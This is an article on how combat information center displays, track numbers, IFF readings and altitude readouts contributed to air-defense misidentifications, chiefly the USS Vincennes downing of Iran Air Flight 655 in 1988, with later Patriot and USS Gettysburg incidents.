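# Track display and symbol design in air-defense combat information centers

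## Combat information centers, tracks and consoles

A combat information center (CIC) is the room in a warship where the crew gathers data from the ship's sensors, identifies each detected object, and directs the weapons. The crew judges aircraft from symbols, numbers and short texts that a computer attaches to radar contacts, and from colleagues' reports over a headset, but rarely sees the aircraft themselves. Land-based air-defense crews work similarly from a shelter near their launchers. Track display and symbol design concerns what the crew's screens show, in what form, and to which crew member.

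Much of the public evidence comes from accidents with two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis is a combat system for US Navy warships. It connects a long-range radar, the SPY-1, to computers that track what the radar detects and control the ship's missiles. Patriot is the US Army's mobile surface-to-air missile system.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and its report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is an unusually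 good record of what a crew had on its screens. Engineers reconstructed the engagement second by second from the ship's data tapes and compared the reconstruction with what witnesses remembered. However, the tapes did not capture what the captain and his two senior watch officers did at their own consoles.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado GR4 on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) also lists an encounter on 25 March, when a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, which destroyed the radar with a missile.

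In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets as they approached their carrier over the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the ships. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable. Such errors have continued on other systems. Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

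### From echo to symbol

Enough data survives from Flight 655 to trace each step by which an aircraft becomes a symbol. At about 0647 Greenwich time, the Vincennes's radar detected something 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet, over the runway at Bandar Abbas. A single echo gives a position and little else. When successive echoes fit one moving object, the computer opens a record of that object's position, course and speed, called a track. The crew then works almost entirely with the track rather than the raw echoes. The track does not include an image of the object. The US Department of Defense investigators noted that the cruiser's radar operators could not tell how large a contact was, whatever its angle to the ship, so they could not use its size on radar to distinguish a wide-bodied airliner from a fighter.

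Each track gets a track number (TN), which crews and computers use to refer to it. The number resembles an airline call sign but belongs to the track record rather than the aircraft. The pilot does not know it, and the system can drop it or reassign it to another track.

The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits a coded radio challenge, and a transponder aboard the aircraft answers with a code of its own. The replies come in several modes:

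- Mode II is a military mode.
- Mode III is open to civil and military aircraft alike, and air traffic controllers use it.
- Mode C gives the aircraft's altitude.
- Mode IV is an encrypted military reply, which Mode 5 has since succeeded.

The Vincennes's system challenged tracks at ranges of five miles or more once a minute and stored the replies with the track. An operator could also challenge an aircraft manually from a separate device, the remote control indicator (RCI), which displayed replies from the range interval the operator had selected. The computer did not always match these replies to a track, so a code could appear only on the RCI. Flight 655 replied in Mode III from takeoff until the missiles struck, using code 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned it.

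In "friend or foe" identification, an encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a Mode III reply or silence does not establish whether it is friendly or hostile. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this point in his endorsement of the investigation. He wrote that Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had not replied in any mode, and that an attacker might well use Mode III as camouflage.

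A track also needs an identity category, such as friend, neutral or hostile, which the crew assigns. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator on the Vincennes labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because a standing order applied that label to every track originating in Iran. The label therefore recorded where the aircraft had come from. Classification is a separate judgment about what kind of object the track is. A track can have an identity without a classification, and errors in the two can arise independently. About three minutes after takeoff, another operator saw what looked like a military IFF reply and announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit.

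Ships share their tracks over a data link, a radio network that carries track records between their computers. The Vincennes used Link 11, and the Gettysburg had the newer Link 16. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as TN 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had detected the same aircraft and reported it as TN 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two records, adopted 4131, and transmitted a message dropping 4474.

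The link carried data about the track but not the reasoning of the people watching it. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, recounts that Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, took the contact for a civilian airliner but assumed that the Aegis cruiser had the better picture, so he kept the assessment to himself. The official investigation reports a weaker judgment, that Carlson rated the track as no threat. The admiral who approved the engagement had less information than either ship. Link 11 was not working on the flagship, and the US Department of Defense investigators concluded that the admiral could not have independently verified the Vincennes's voice reports.

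The CIC screens now showed the airliner as a symbol. To see the track's data, an operator had to hook it, which means selecting its symbol on the console. Aegis reports also call this having a track "in close control". The crew could then pass the data on by voice. At 0649, for example, the cruiser warned the unidentified aircraft over a distress frequency, giving its course, speed and altitude.

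### The Aegis room in 1988

When an operator hooked a track, its details appeared on the character read-out (CRO), a small text screen on the console. The CRO showed one track at a time, in words and digits. It listed the track number, identity, grid coordinates, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, bearing and range, along with a measure of how well the system was tracking the object.

The senior officers also had four large screen displays (LSDs), flat vertical panels 42 inches square. These showed the tactical picture as a map seen from above. Each track appeared as a symbol with a velocity leader, a line indicating its course and speed. Operators could set the scale from 8 to 2,048 nautical miles, add coastlines, air lanes and circles, and attach a text tag of up to 24 characters to any track. The LSDs could not show altitude in real time.

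The choice of scale mattered because a display scaled for a gun battle a few miles away cannot show an aircraft taking off 47 miles away. During the engagement, two of the four screens were set to 8 miles and a third to 64. Someone had expanded the captain's own display from 16 miles to 64 before the air engagement.

The main positions in the air engagement were these:

| Position | Work on 3 July 1988 |
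|---|---|
| Commanding officer (Captain William Rogers) | Made the decision to fire and turned the firing key |
| Tactical action officer (TAO) | Handled the surface battle and the ship's maneuvers; also had authority to release weapons |
| Force anti-air warfare coordinator, call sign "Golf Whiskey" (GW) | Directed the air picture, advised the captain on air threats, and spoke to the task force by radio |
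| Anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) | Entered the orders to engage at a console |
| Tactical information coordinator (TIC) | Reported tracks to other ships and over the internal voice circuits |
| Identification supervisor (IDS) | Challenged aircraft by IFF and announced the results |
| Air detector tracker | Hooked new air tracks and gave them an identity category |
| Missile system supervisor (MSS) | Requested fire-control radars and authorized the launch at a console |

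Rogers had changed the ship's usual organization for the Persian Gulf, placing a trusted and experienced officer in the GW seat to his left. Typically, an operator read information about an aircraft from a CRO and reported it over an internal circuit, and GW listened and summarized it for Rogers. Rogers usually did not consult his own CRO because he thought the operators were better trained to read one. GW also had a CRO but relied on spoken reports. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the officer testified, referring to colleagues who had proved reliable in the past.

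These reports were carried on internal net 15, which the ship's battle doctrine reserved for the warfare coordinators, but other stations were also connected to it. The net's quality deteriorated, and the crew had to switch between nets 15 and 16. Witnesses told US Department of Defense investigators that traffic was heavy and that it was hard to get information across. Operators knew the standard procedure for calling one another but did not always use it.

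Crowe considered dependence on spoken reports unavoidable, arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that the displays of 1988 influenced the captain mostly through what other people read from them and chose to repeat.

### What Aegis decided and what the crew decided

The computers formed the tracks, numbered them, matched them with those of other ships and collected the IFF replies. They could also assign identities using rules the crew had loaded. One rule on the Vincennes would label an unidentified air track as assumed enemy if it was more than 30 miles away and flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 never exceeded 14,000 feet or 400 knots before the missiles hit, so the rule did not apply to it, and a person assigned its "assumed enemy" label.

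Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type. Crowe wrote in the US Department of Defense report that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked", and that this decision remained a matter for human judgment. His description is fair, but the displays did not distinguish human judgments from measured data. At 0650 an operator tagged the airliner's symbol on the LSD as an F-14, and from then on the shared map showed one person's inference beside a position and speed that the radar had measured.

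Firing required human action at several points, and the software enforced the order of the steps, but none of these safeguards tested whether the target was an F-14. Starting at 06:52, the MSS pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar more than twenty times without success, because the AAWC had not completed the authorization. The AAWC pressed "engage" four times and each time received the message "select weapon". Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and three seconds later the AAWC found the correct button, marked for the Standard missile. The MSS authorized firing at 06:54:19, and the first missile left the ship three seconds later. It hit at 06:54:43, and eight seconds after that the system assessed a kill and notified the AAWC.

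### The Patriot control station

A Patriot crew is much smaller. Two operators sit in the engagement control station, a shelter connected to the radar and the launchers. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage. The tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Bertuccelli's course presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which drew on an Army field manual and press interviews, describes a console with a round situation display that shows tracks, defended areas, weapon control zones and predicted intercept points. Green stands for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. A single-color panel below the display shows missile status. The operators can challenge an aircraft by IFF and, if it remains unknown, call up its flight history. The buttons to engage and to override are directly in front of them.

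Patriot differs most from the Aegis of 1988 in how much of the firing decision a crew can hand over. In semi-automatic mode the crew responds to prompts from the system, and in automatic mode the system engages targets without crew input. The argument for automatic mode is that crews have little time, because Patriot also defends against ballistic missiles. Bertuccelli gives flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type and six to seven for another. He puts identification at 10 to 60 seconds, with about 20 seconds before it for detection and another 20 after it to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Operators in automatic mode don't have to approve each shot, but they do have to notice when the system is about to take a wrong one and stop it within that same short period.

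## Track numbers and IFF codes attached to the wrong aircraft

The Vincennes's computer tracked Flight 655 correctly from the runway to the point of impact, but crew members attributed to it a military IFF code that it never sent and a speed of about 445 knots, some 60 knots faster than it flew. They may have made both errors by attaching another aircraft's information to the airliner. The Navy's investigators worked out how this probably happened with the code. The speed may have come from a distant jet that was given the airliner's former track number during the engagement, but the evidence for that is weaker than some later accounts suggest.

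### How ships on a data link number the same aircraft

Two ships on a data link often detect the same aircraft at about the same time. Each ship's computer opens its own track and assigns its own number, so the aircraft briefly has two records. Each computer then compares its own tracks with those it received over the link. When two tracks agree closely enough in position, course and speed, the computer treats them as one object, a step known as correlation. The ships keep one number and release the other, which they can later assign to a different track.

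Correlation can miss a match, which leaves two symbols on the screen for one aircraft, or make a false match, which puts two aircraft under one number. The US Department of Defense investigators called two tracks under one link number a "dual designation". They looked for it in the Vincennes's data because it can lead to a "crossover", in which data about one aircraft appear under another's number.

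Renumbering can cause trouble even when correlation works perfectly. The computer continues to track the aircraft under its new number, but a person who has learned the old number needs to be told about the change. Released numbers also have to be reused. Every track number in the investigators' timeline has four digits, each between 0 and 7, which gives all the ships on a link only 4,096 combinations to share.

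When two ships give the same aircraft different track numbers, the crew whose number is dropped has to learn the other one. On 3 July 1988 the ships kept 4131, the number used by the frigate Sides. Her crew had followed the aircraft under that number from the start, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute and based largely on interviews with her captain, David Carlson. The crew of the Vincennes, whose captain was about to decide whether to fire, had to switch from 4474 to 4131 within about a minute of first reporting the aircraft.

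### The reuse of TN 4474

The US Department of Defense timeline makes it possible to follow the number 4474 alongside the airliner:

| Greenwich time | Aircraft under TN 4474 | Position of the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | The airliner, reported by the Vincennes | 47 miles from the cruiser, 900 feet |
| 0648 | None, once the Vincennes had adopted the Sides's number, 4131 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots |
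| 0651 | A friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the southeast, reported by HMS Manchester | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots |
| 0652 | The same strike aircraft, at 110 miles, 11,900 feet and 448 knots | 25 miles and 8,400 feet, closing and climbing at about 360 knots |
| 0654 | None; the system had dropped the track | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots |

HMS Manchester, a British warship outside the Strait of Hormuz, was about 150 miles from the engagement. It joined Link 11 at 0651 and left a minute later. The investigators did not explain why the ship used track number 4474. One likely reason is that it had not been on the link at 0647, when 4474 was the airliner's track number, so its computer had no record of that use.

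The link's membership changed throughout the engagement. The Vincennes's connection went down for 28 seconds at 0649, just after the renumbering. Another British ship, HMS Beaver, joined in the same minute, and a radar aircraft from the carrier USS Forrestal began transmitting at 0653. A ship that joins late brings its own tracks and track numbers, and its computer may have no record of the numbers that other ships have just released. The Gettysburg also had dropouts on its Link 16 connection in 2024.

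At 0652 an operator at a position labeled FC-1 on the Vincennes hooked track 4474 for five seconds. The operator's read-out would have shown the strike aircraft at 110 miles on a bearing of 139 degrees. Forty seconds later the system dropped the track.

### Did the captain ask about the wrong aircraft?

Cox, writing as director of the Navy's history command, links the reused number directly to the decision to fire. In this account, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474 and got the answer "TN 4474 is descending, speed 450 knots." The answer described a US Navy jet descending toward its carrier in the Gulf of Oman, but the listeners thought it described the aircraft approaching them. Cox lists two sources, the Fogarty report and the historian David Crist's book *The Twilight War* (2012). The Fogarty timeline contains neither the question nor the answer.

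The reported speeds are the best evidence for this account. The identification supervisor recalled the target flying at 445 knots, and the operator who gave warnings on the international distress frequency recalled 450. The ship's message to its superiors after the shootdown also gave 445. Before the missiles hit, the system never showed the airliner at much more than 385 knots. The strike aircraft was flying at 448, so close to the recalled figures that coincidence seems unlikely.

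The hook at FC-1 also suggests that the reused number misled at least one person in the room. At 0647 the same position was one of seven that had hooked 4474 when it was still assigned to the airliner. An operator who remembered the old number and entered it again five minutes later would have called up the strike aircraft. He might then have noticed the range of 110 miles and moved on, which would fit a hook of only five seconds. This is an inference, since the timeline records what the operator selected but not why.

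The air detector tracker's testimony also fits this explanation. He recalled that the target reached its highest altitude, 12,000 feet, at a range of 25 miles and then descended between 25 and 20 miles. The system showed the airliner at 8,400 feet at 25 miles, but it showed the strike aircraft at 11,900 feet at about that time. Someone who heard the strike aircraft's altitude and then read the airliner's would have concluded that the target had descended more than 2,000 feet. The tracker also said that he announced the decrease over an internal voice circuit without giving a track number, so his listeners could not have checked which aircraft he meant.

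However, the crew's recollections contained many errors of this size. GW, the captain's air-warfare adviser, recalled an altitude of 9,800 feet when the airliner was 38 to 40 miles away, although the ship's radio warning at 40 miles had given 4,000 feet. With so many mistaken altitudes in the testimony, one could match the strike aircraft's by chance.

There are also several problems with the idea that a question about 4474 produced the reports of a descent:

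- **The console.** The only hook of the reused 4474 in the timeline took place at FC-1. The timeline attributes no spoken report to that operator, and it does not show the main source of the "descending" reports, the tactical information coordinator (TIC), hooking the strike aircraft.
- **The coordinator's knowledge.** The TIC testified that the number changed to 4131 while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. He therefore knew about the renumbering, at least when he testified.
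- **The timing.** Even if the operator hooked 4474 in the last second of 0652, the system had dropped it by about 0653:45. Crowe's endorsement puts the first report of decreasing altitude 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire at 0654:05, so the track had gone or was about to go. The TIC recalled further reports at 11 miles and closer, when 4474 was no longer in the system.
- **The altitude.** The recalled speed of 445 knots came with an altitude of 7,800 feet, about 4,000 feet below the strike aircraft. One reading of 11,900 feet also cannot show whether that aircraft was descending.

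Fogarty's opinion that no crossover occurred on Link 11 does not rule out the later account. He based it on his finding that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the period of interest. The later account concerns 4474, which referred to two aircraft at different times. A search for dual designations of 4131 would not have revealed that someone was using an old number.

The tapes also lack the console actions of Rogers, GW and the tactical action officer, so they cannot show whether any of them hooked 4474. General George Crist, whose US Central Command had ordered the investigation, wrote that Rogers's display and hook remained on the gunboats, so Rogers could easily have missed a change of number on somebody else's read-out and kept using the old one.

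The reused number may explain the figure of 445 knots and perhaps an early impression that the target was descending. It poorly explains the repeated reports in the last half-minute. Cox presents the exchange as an established event, but the surviving data don't establish it.

The explanation was in print by June 1992 in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Dotterway (1992), who had interviewed Rogers, attributes the explanation to him. Rogers had an obvious interest in blaming the track numbers, but Dotterway tested the explanation, using regression, correlation and scatter plots to compare the altitudes, speeds, ranges and times that witnesses recalled with those the system had recorded. Dotterway concludes that the results support Rogers's argument about track numbers and a second aircraft, and that the failure to tell two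 aircraft apart mattered more than stress.

This kind of analysis can show that the recalled figures do not describe the airliner's flight. It is harder to show that they describe another aircraft, because the witnesses worked in the same room, heard the same reports and testified afterwards. Dotterway also had to rely on unclassified material. The US Department of Defense's redacted version omits the entries about the Sides's number and HMS Manchester but keeps the five-second hook. A reader of it could still learn that 4474 had been the airliner's first number, but not how the number came to belong to an aircraft 110 miles away.

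### A military code from the runway

The IFF error is better documented. At about 0650 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 after seeing the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using that code. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment, and the Vincennes's system recorded only the airliner's correct reply, Mode III 6760.

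US Department of Defense investigators traced the false reading to the range interval, or gate, that the supervisor had selected on the remote control indicator (RCI). The gate lay over the airfield when he hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. He kept the track hooked for almost 90 seconds, while the symbol on his console moved toward the ship with the airliner and the gate stayed near the runway. He would have had to move the gate by hand to keep challenging the airliner.

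The supervisor was therefore looking at one aircraft on his console while checking for replies from another on his IFF device. By 0650 the airliner was 34 miles from the ship, 13 miles closer than when the radar had first detected it. A reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield could still appear on the RCI, and he had good reason to assume that it came from the track he had hooked.

The curve of the earth would normally block a signal from a parked aircraft that far away over the sea, but the weather that morning made it possible for the signal to travel the distance. Analysts at the Joint Electronic Warfare Center concluded from the ship's readings that there was a strong duct, a layer of air that bends radio waves so that they follow the sea, extending to about 485 feet above the surface. They found that the duct would greatly increase the range of both the ship's radar and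 its IFF system.

The investigators could not identify the aircraft that replied. Fogarty named an F-14, an F-4 and a C-130 transport as possibilities, and General Crist wrote that the source could not be verified. Cox considers an F-14 most likely, which is plausible but goes beyond the official evidence. Fogarty also noted that operators might have confused two similar codes. An Iranian C-130 that took off at almost the same time as the ship fired its missiles was replying in Mode I with the code 11, and "I-11" could look like "II-1100" on an RCI. The C-130 appeared on radar only at 0654, so its takeoff cannot explain an announcement made four minutes earlier, though it could have influenced what operators later remembered.

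Crew members gave different accounts of where the code appeared. The air detector tracker said that when the target was 20 miles away, he saw a Mode II reply once on his RCI but not on his character read-out (CRO). An air controller said that he saw 1100 on his CRO. The tapes show that the computer never matched a Mode II reply to the airliner's track, which contradicts the controller's account.

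This difference between the two devices could have helped the crew, because only the RCI could show replies that the computer had not matched to a track. A military code on the RCI and only a civil one on the CRO should have suggested that there might be two aircraft. The operators had to notice the mismatch themselves and know what it meant, and by then someone had already announced an F-14 over the voice circuit.

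After the Mode II report, the TIC challenged the track again and received only Mode III. According to the timeline, he still reported the aircraft as an F-14 over a radio circuit in the same minute. The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that Rogers, in his book *Storm Center*, described asking again for verification of the military code just before he authorized firing, and being told it was correct. If his memory is accurate, two checks failed to correct the wrong code. The TIC's Mode III reading should have counted for more than the original Mode II reading, but the crew could easily reconcile the two because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

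Operators also misreported the airliner's Mode III code. Several on the Vincennes recalled 6675 instead of 6760, and the ship's message after the engagement contained the same mistake. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect memory. But one air controller said he wrote 6675 on his console shortly before the missiles hit. If he was right, the wrong code was already circulating during the engagement, and imperfect memory cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps one person misread or misheard the code and others repeated the error.

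The mistake mattered because people used the digits to judge what kind of aircraft it was. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a code in the 6700 series indicated a commercial aircraft. Operators on the Sides also misremembered the code, as 6700, 6707 or 6710, but all three are in that series. One of them read 6707 and judged the aircraft to be a "haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service. Ships had no authoritative list for checking such judgments. US Department of Defense investigators found that the only information on civil and military codes came from notes that ships in the Gulf passed to their successors.

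Senior officers disagreed about how much the Mode II reading mattered. General Crist called the resulting F-14 label a "positive, authoritative identification". Crowe thought the error was not critical, since without it the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe is right that removing the code would not have cleared the airliner, but he gives too little weight to the code's effect on the people reporting to Rogers. Fogarty concluded that the TIC and the identification supervisor became convinced they were watching an F-14 after the Mode II report, and that the TIC then unconsciously distorted other data to fit. The code may therefore have affected the evidence that reached Rogers as well as the label on the target.

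### Keeping labels with the right aircraft

To address the IFF error, Fogarty recommended that the Chief of Naval Operations investigate the best way to add a mode that would "slave" the RCI gate to a hooked track, so that the gate would move with the aircraft. He also asked for a review of IFF training and for advice to Aegis ships on the advantages and drawbacks of the RCI's settings. Crowe supported the technical improvements. Because Fogarty's recommendation called for a study, it does not by itself show that the Navy installed the new mode.

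With a gate slaved to the hooked track, operators would not have to remember to move it by hand during a fight. Manual control would still be useful, because an operator may want to challenge an area where the radar has not yet formed a track. But with two modes, an operator could wrongly believe that the gate is following an aircraft. Drawing the gate on the map along with the hooked symbol would let the operator see whether it is.

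Even a slaved gate would not have separated the airliner from the parked military aircraft at takeoff, because they were at nearly the same range and both could have replied within the gate. For this case, the console would need to mark a reply as "not matched to a track" until the computer had matched it to one. Repeating the challenge a minute later would also help, as the TIC's second challenge did, if the display showed the new result beside the old one.

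Fogarty made no recommendation about track numbers, which is consistent with his finding that no crossover had occurred. Still, the timeline suggests some possible protections, the simplest of which is to keep a released number out of use for a while. The Vincennes gave up 4474 at 0648, and the number was back on the link by 0651. A 15-minute delay would have outlasted the whole air engagement.

The Vincennes could not have enforced such a delay alone, because the number was reissued by a ship that had just joined the link. All the ships would need to follow the same rule, and a ship joining the link would need a list of recently released numbers. Alternatively, each ship could have its own block of numbers that no other ship can issue. Both methods are easier when more numbers are available. Link 16 track numbers have five characters and can include letters, which allows more than half a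 million of them. There is then less need to reuse numbers quickly, but people still have to learn a new number whenever two tracks merge.

Operators would therefore benefit from a visible notice of the change, such as "4474 is now 4131" beside the symbol and on the read-out of anyone who had hooked the track. But ships on a busy link merge tracks often, and crews would soon ignore notices of every merger. The notices could be limited to tracks that someone has hooked or that the system has marked as important. The Vincennes's system marked the airliner as "tactically significant" at 0648, so it already had a basis for selecting tracks. The notice would also have to appear on the large screen or go out by voice, because a message on the operators' read-outs would not have reached a captain who was watching gunboats.

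The console could also keep the old number as an alias, which works best if the system delays reusing that number. A person who entered 4474 at 0650 would have seen the airliner, with a note that its number was now 4131. At 0652, after HMS Manchester's report, the same entry would have matched two aircraft. The console should show both and let the operator choose, because selecting one without telling the operator could cause the error the alias is meant to prevent.

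Crews can guard against such mix-ups without new software by giving a range and bearing whenever they report on a numbered track. In the exchange that Cox describes, "descending, speed 450 knots" could have applied to either aircraft. The read-out that showed the speed also showed a bearing of 139 and a range of 110 miles, which could not have applied to the target about 25 miles away to the north.

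## Altitude readouts and the climbing airliner reported as descending

Flight 655 climbed from takeoff until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet, but Rogers recalled hearing that it was losing altitude as it approached his ship. An airliner leaving an airport normally climbs, while an aircraft descending toward a warship at increasing speed looks like an attacker. Many other clues in the Gulf were ambiguous, and US Department of Defense investigators considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. However, neither the CRO nor the LSDs showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

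### Reading a climb from single numbers

The CRO gave a hooked track's current altitude in digits, but not its vertical rate or previous altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the altitude, remember it, wait, read it again and subtract. In the last minute before firing, the airliner's range fell by about a mile and its altitude rose by roughly 300 feet every ten seconds.

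The LSDs could not show altitude in real time. An operator could only have typed it into a track's text tag, where it would have been out of date within seconds. The operator who controlled the SPY-1 radar also had no altitude readout on his console, but he recalled hearing, when the target was 12 miles away, that it had dropped in altitude.

The consoles first showed the altitude that the airliner's transponder sent in Mode C, then switched at about 0650 to the radar's own measurement. The radar seems to have read higher than the transponder, whereas a switch to a lower reading could have produced a false descent. The radar gave 13,500 feet at impact, while the last transponder reply, three seconds earlier, gave 12,900.

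The recorded altitudes show that the airliner was climbing. It was at 12,370 feet at 0654:00 and 12,950 feet at 0654:22, when the first missile left the ship, a climb of about 1,580 feet per minute. General Crist wrote that the TIC had reported a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. At 385 knots, or about 6.4 nautical miles per minute, that is a descent of about 6,400 feet per minute. Over ten seconds, the altitude on the CRO would have risen by about 260 feet, while an aircraft descending as reported would have lost about 1,070 feet.

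The crew read out much of this climb in the ship's radio warnings. As the range fell from 40 miles to 20, the altitudes they gave rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The air detector tracker gave the warnings on the military distress frequency, including those with the first three figures. Yet he later remembered the aircraft starting to descend more than 20 miles from the ship. Reading correct altitudes aloud one at a time evidently did not leave him with a correct memory of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

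### Recorded and recalled altitudes

The table compares some of the crew's recollections with the altitudes that US Department of Defense investigators recovered from the ship's tapes:

| Range from the ship | Who recalled it | Recalled altitude | Recorded altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 40 miles | GW | 9,800 feet | About 4,000 feet |
| 30 miles | An air controller | 9,000 feet | About 7,000 feet |
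| 25 miles | Air detector tracker | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| 22 miles | Combat systems coordinator | 10,300 feet | 9,200 feet |
| 15 miles | TIC | 11,000 feet | 11,000 to 11,400 feet |
| 15 miles | The same air controller | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| About a minute before launch, by his account | IDS | 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,000 feet, climbing |
| 10 miles | TIC | 10,000 feet, descending | 12,950 feet |
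| 10 miles | Air detector tracker | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Missile impact | MSS | 7,000 feet, at 6 miles | 13,500 feet, at 8 miles |

Dotterway made a fuller comparison of 18 recalled altitudes and found errors of up to 7,000 feet, which tended to grow as the engagement went on. Seven of the eight altitudes recalled for times before 0653 were too high, and nine of the ten for later times were too low. Sixteen of the 18 figures lie between 7,000 and 12,000 feet, although the airliner's real altitude more than tripled over the same period. People may have remembered a plausible altitude for the target without remembering when they saw it.

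An early altitude figure that is too high can make later correct readings look like a descent. If GW had believed during the engagement that the aircraft was at 9,800 feet when it was 40 miles away, the correct figure of 7,000 feet at 30 miles would have suggested a loss of 2,800 feet. The CRO would not have helped him notice the mistake, because the earlier altitude was no longer on the screen.

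Dotterway instead interpreted the pattern as evidence that the crew had been describing two aircraft. In the thesis, Dotterway separated recollections within about 2,000 feet of the recorded altitude from those further off, and found that the first group rose over time while the second fell. But this method almost guarantees that the first group will rise, since figures chosen for their closeness to a climbing aircraft's altitude will also climb. The second group consists largely of low figures from the last minute, which could have come from a second aircraft, misreading or faulty memory.

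### Why the crew reported a descent

The TIC was the main source of the reports. He began updating the target's range on the internal voice circuit when it was about 15 miles away, taking "every open spot" because he feared the gun battle would distract the senior officers. Fogarty suggested that the TIC might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or might have confused range and altitude on his CRO.

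The second version fits the details of the TIC's testimony well. He recalled an altitude of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Someone who, from 11 miles on, mistook the range for the altitude in thousands of feet would have seen the same thing. This misreading would also produce an apparent descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gave. The two figures were easy to confuse at that moment because at 0654:00 the airliner was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet. After that, the range kept falling while the altitude kept rising.

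The first version is harder to reconcile with the TIC's testimony that he had reported both range and altitude. Neither version explains why the MSS remembered the altitude decreasing at 20 miles, or why the operator who tagged the airliner as an F-14 remembered it descending from 8,000 feet even earlier. Confusing range with altitude at those distances would have given figures of 20,000 feet or more.

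Fogarty also relied on a psychological explanation. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the formal hearings closed, and the investigators asked them whether conditions in the CIC had affected the crew's ability to perceive and relay data. The two specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects a particular sequence of events unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit it. The TIC believed that an Iranian F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings, and in that scenario a descent toward the ship would come next.

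Scenario fulfillment may explain why the mistake went in the direction of an attack and why nobody corrected it, but it explains less convincingly how the TIC arrived at his numbers. He had taken the target for an F-14 since about 0650, yet his altitude figure was still nearly right more than three minutes later, at 15 miles. The belief therefore did not stop him from reading rising altitudes. It could have made him less likely to question a falling number once he had misread one, so the two explanations work better together than either does alone.

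Some of the low altitudes probably came from the falling wreckage. The system kept tracking it and recorded 10,500 feet at 0655:04, 8,300 feet at 0655:14 and 6,500 feet at 0655:24. The wreckage would have passed through 7,800 feet at around 0655:17, about 55 seconds after the first missile left the ship. Fogarty used this to explain the air control supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles.

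The same explanation may account for testimony that Fogarty did not apply it to. The figure of 7,800 feet also appears in the recollections of the IDS, the air detector tracker and the operator who gave warnings on the international distress frequency, as well as in the ship's message after the engagement. Another crew member recalled hearing it after the missiles had been fired. The number may have spread through the room at that point, and crew members may later have remembered it as coming from the preceding minute. But falling wreckage cannot explain a descent that someone reported before the missile hit.

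The reused track number is another possible source of the early reports, though it fits the recalled speeds better than the final altitudes.

The investigators could not establish exactly when the reports began. Crowe placed the first report of decreasing altitude between 15 and 12 miles, 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire. The TIC recalled no decrease until 11 miles, which the airliner reached within a few seconds of Rogers turning the key. Crist wrote that GW had told the captain of a rapid descent during the final minute and forty seconds. The investigators do not list the internal circuit as recorded, so these accounts could not be checked against a recording. If the TIC remembered the ranges correctly, his own reports of a descent came almost too late to affect the decision.

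### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The crew of the frigate USS Sides also tracked the airliner and saw it climbing. One console operator noted it rising to 5,000 feet, another watched it reach 9,000 or 10,000, and an observer saw it continue to 10,000 or 11,000 as it passed its closest point to the frigate.

The frigate's crew also misremembered some figures, though they correctly recalled that the airliner was climbing. The tactical action officer recalled an altitude of about 10,000 feet shortly after takeoff, when the Vincennes's system showed 2,500. Another crew member recalled a speed of 480 knots, well above the airliner's actual speed.

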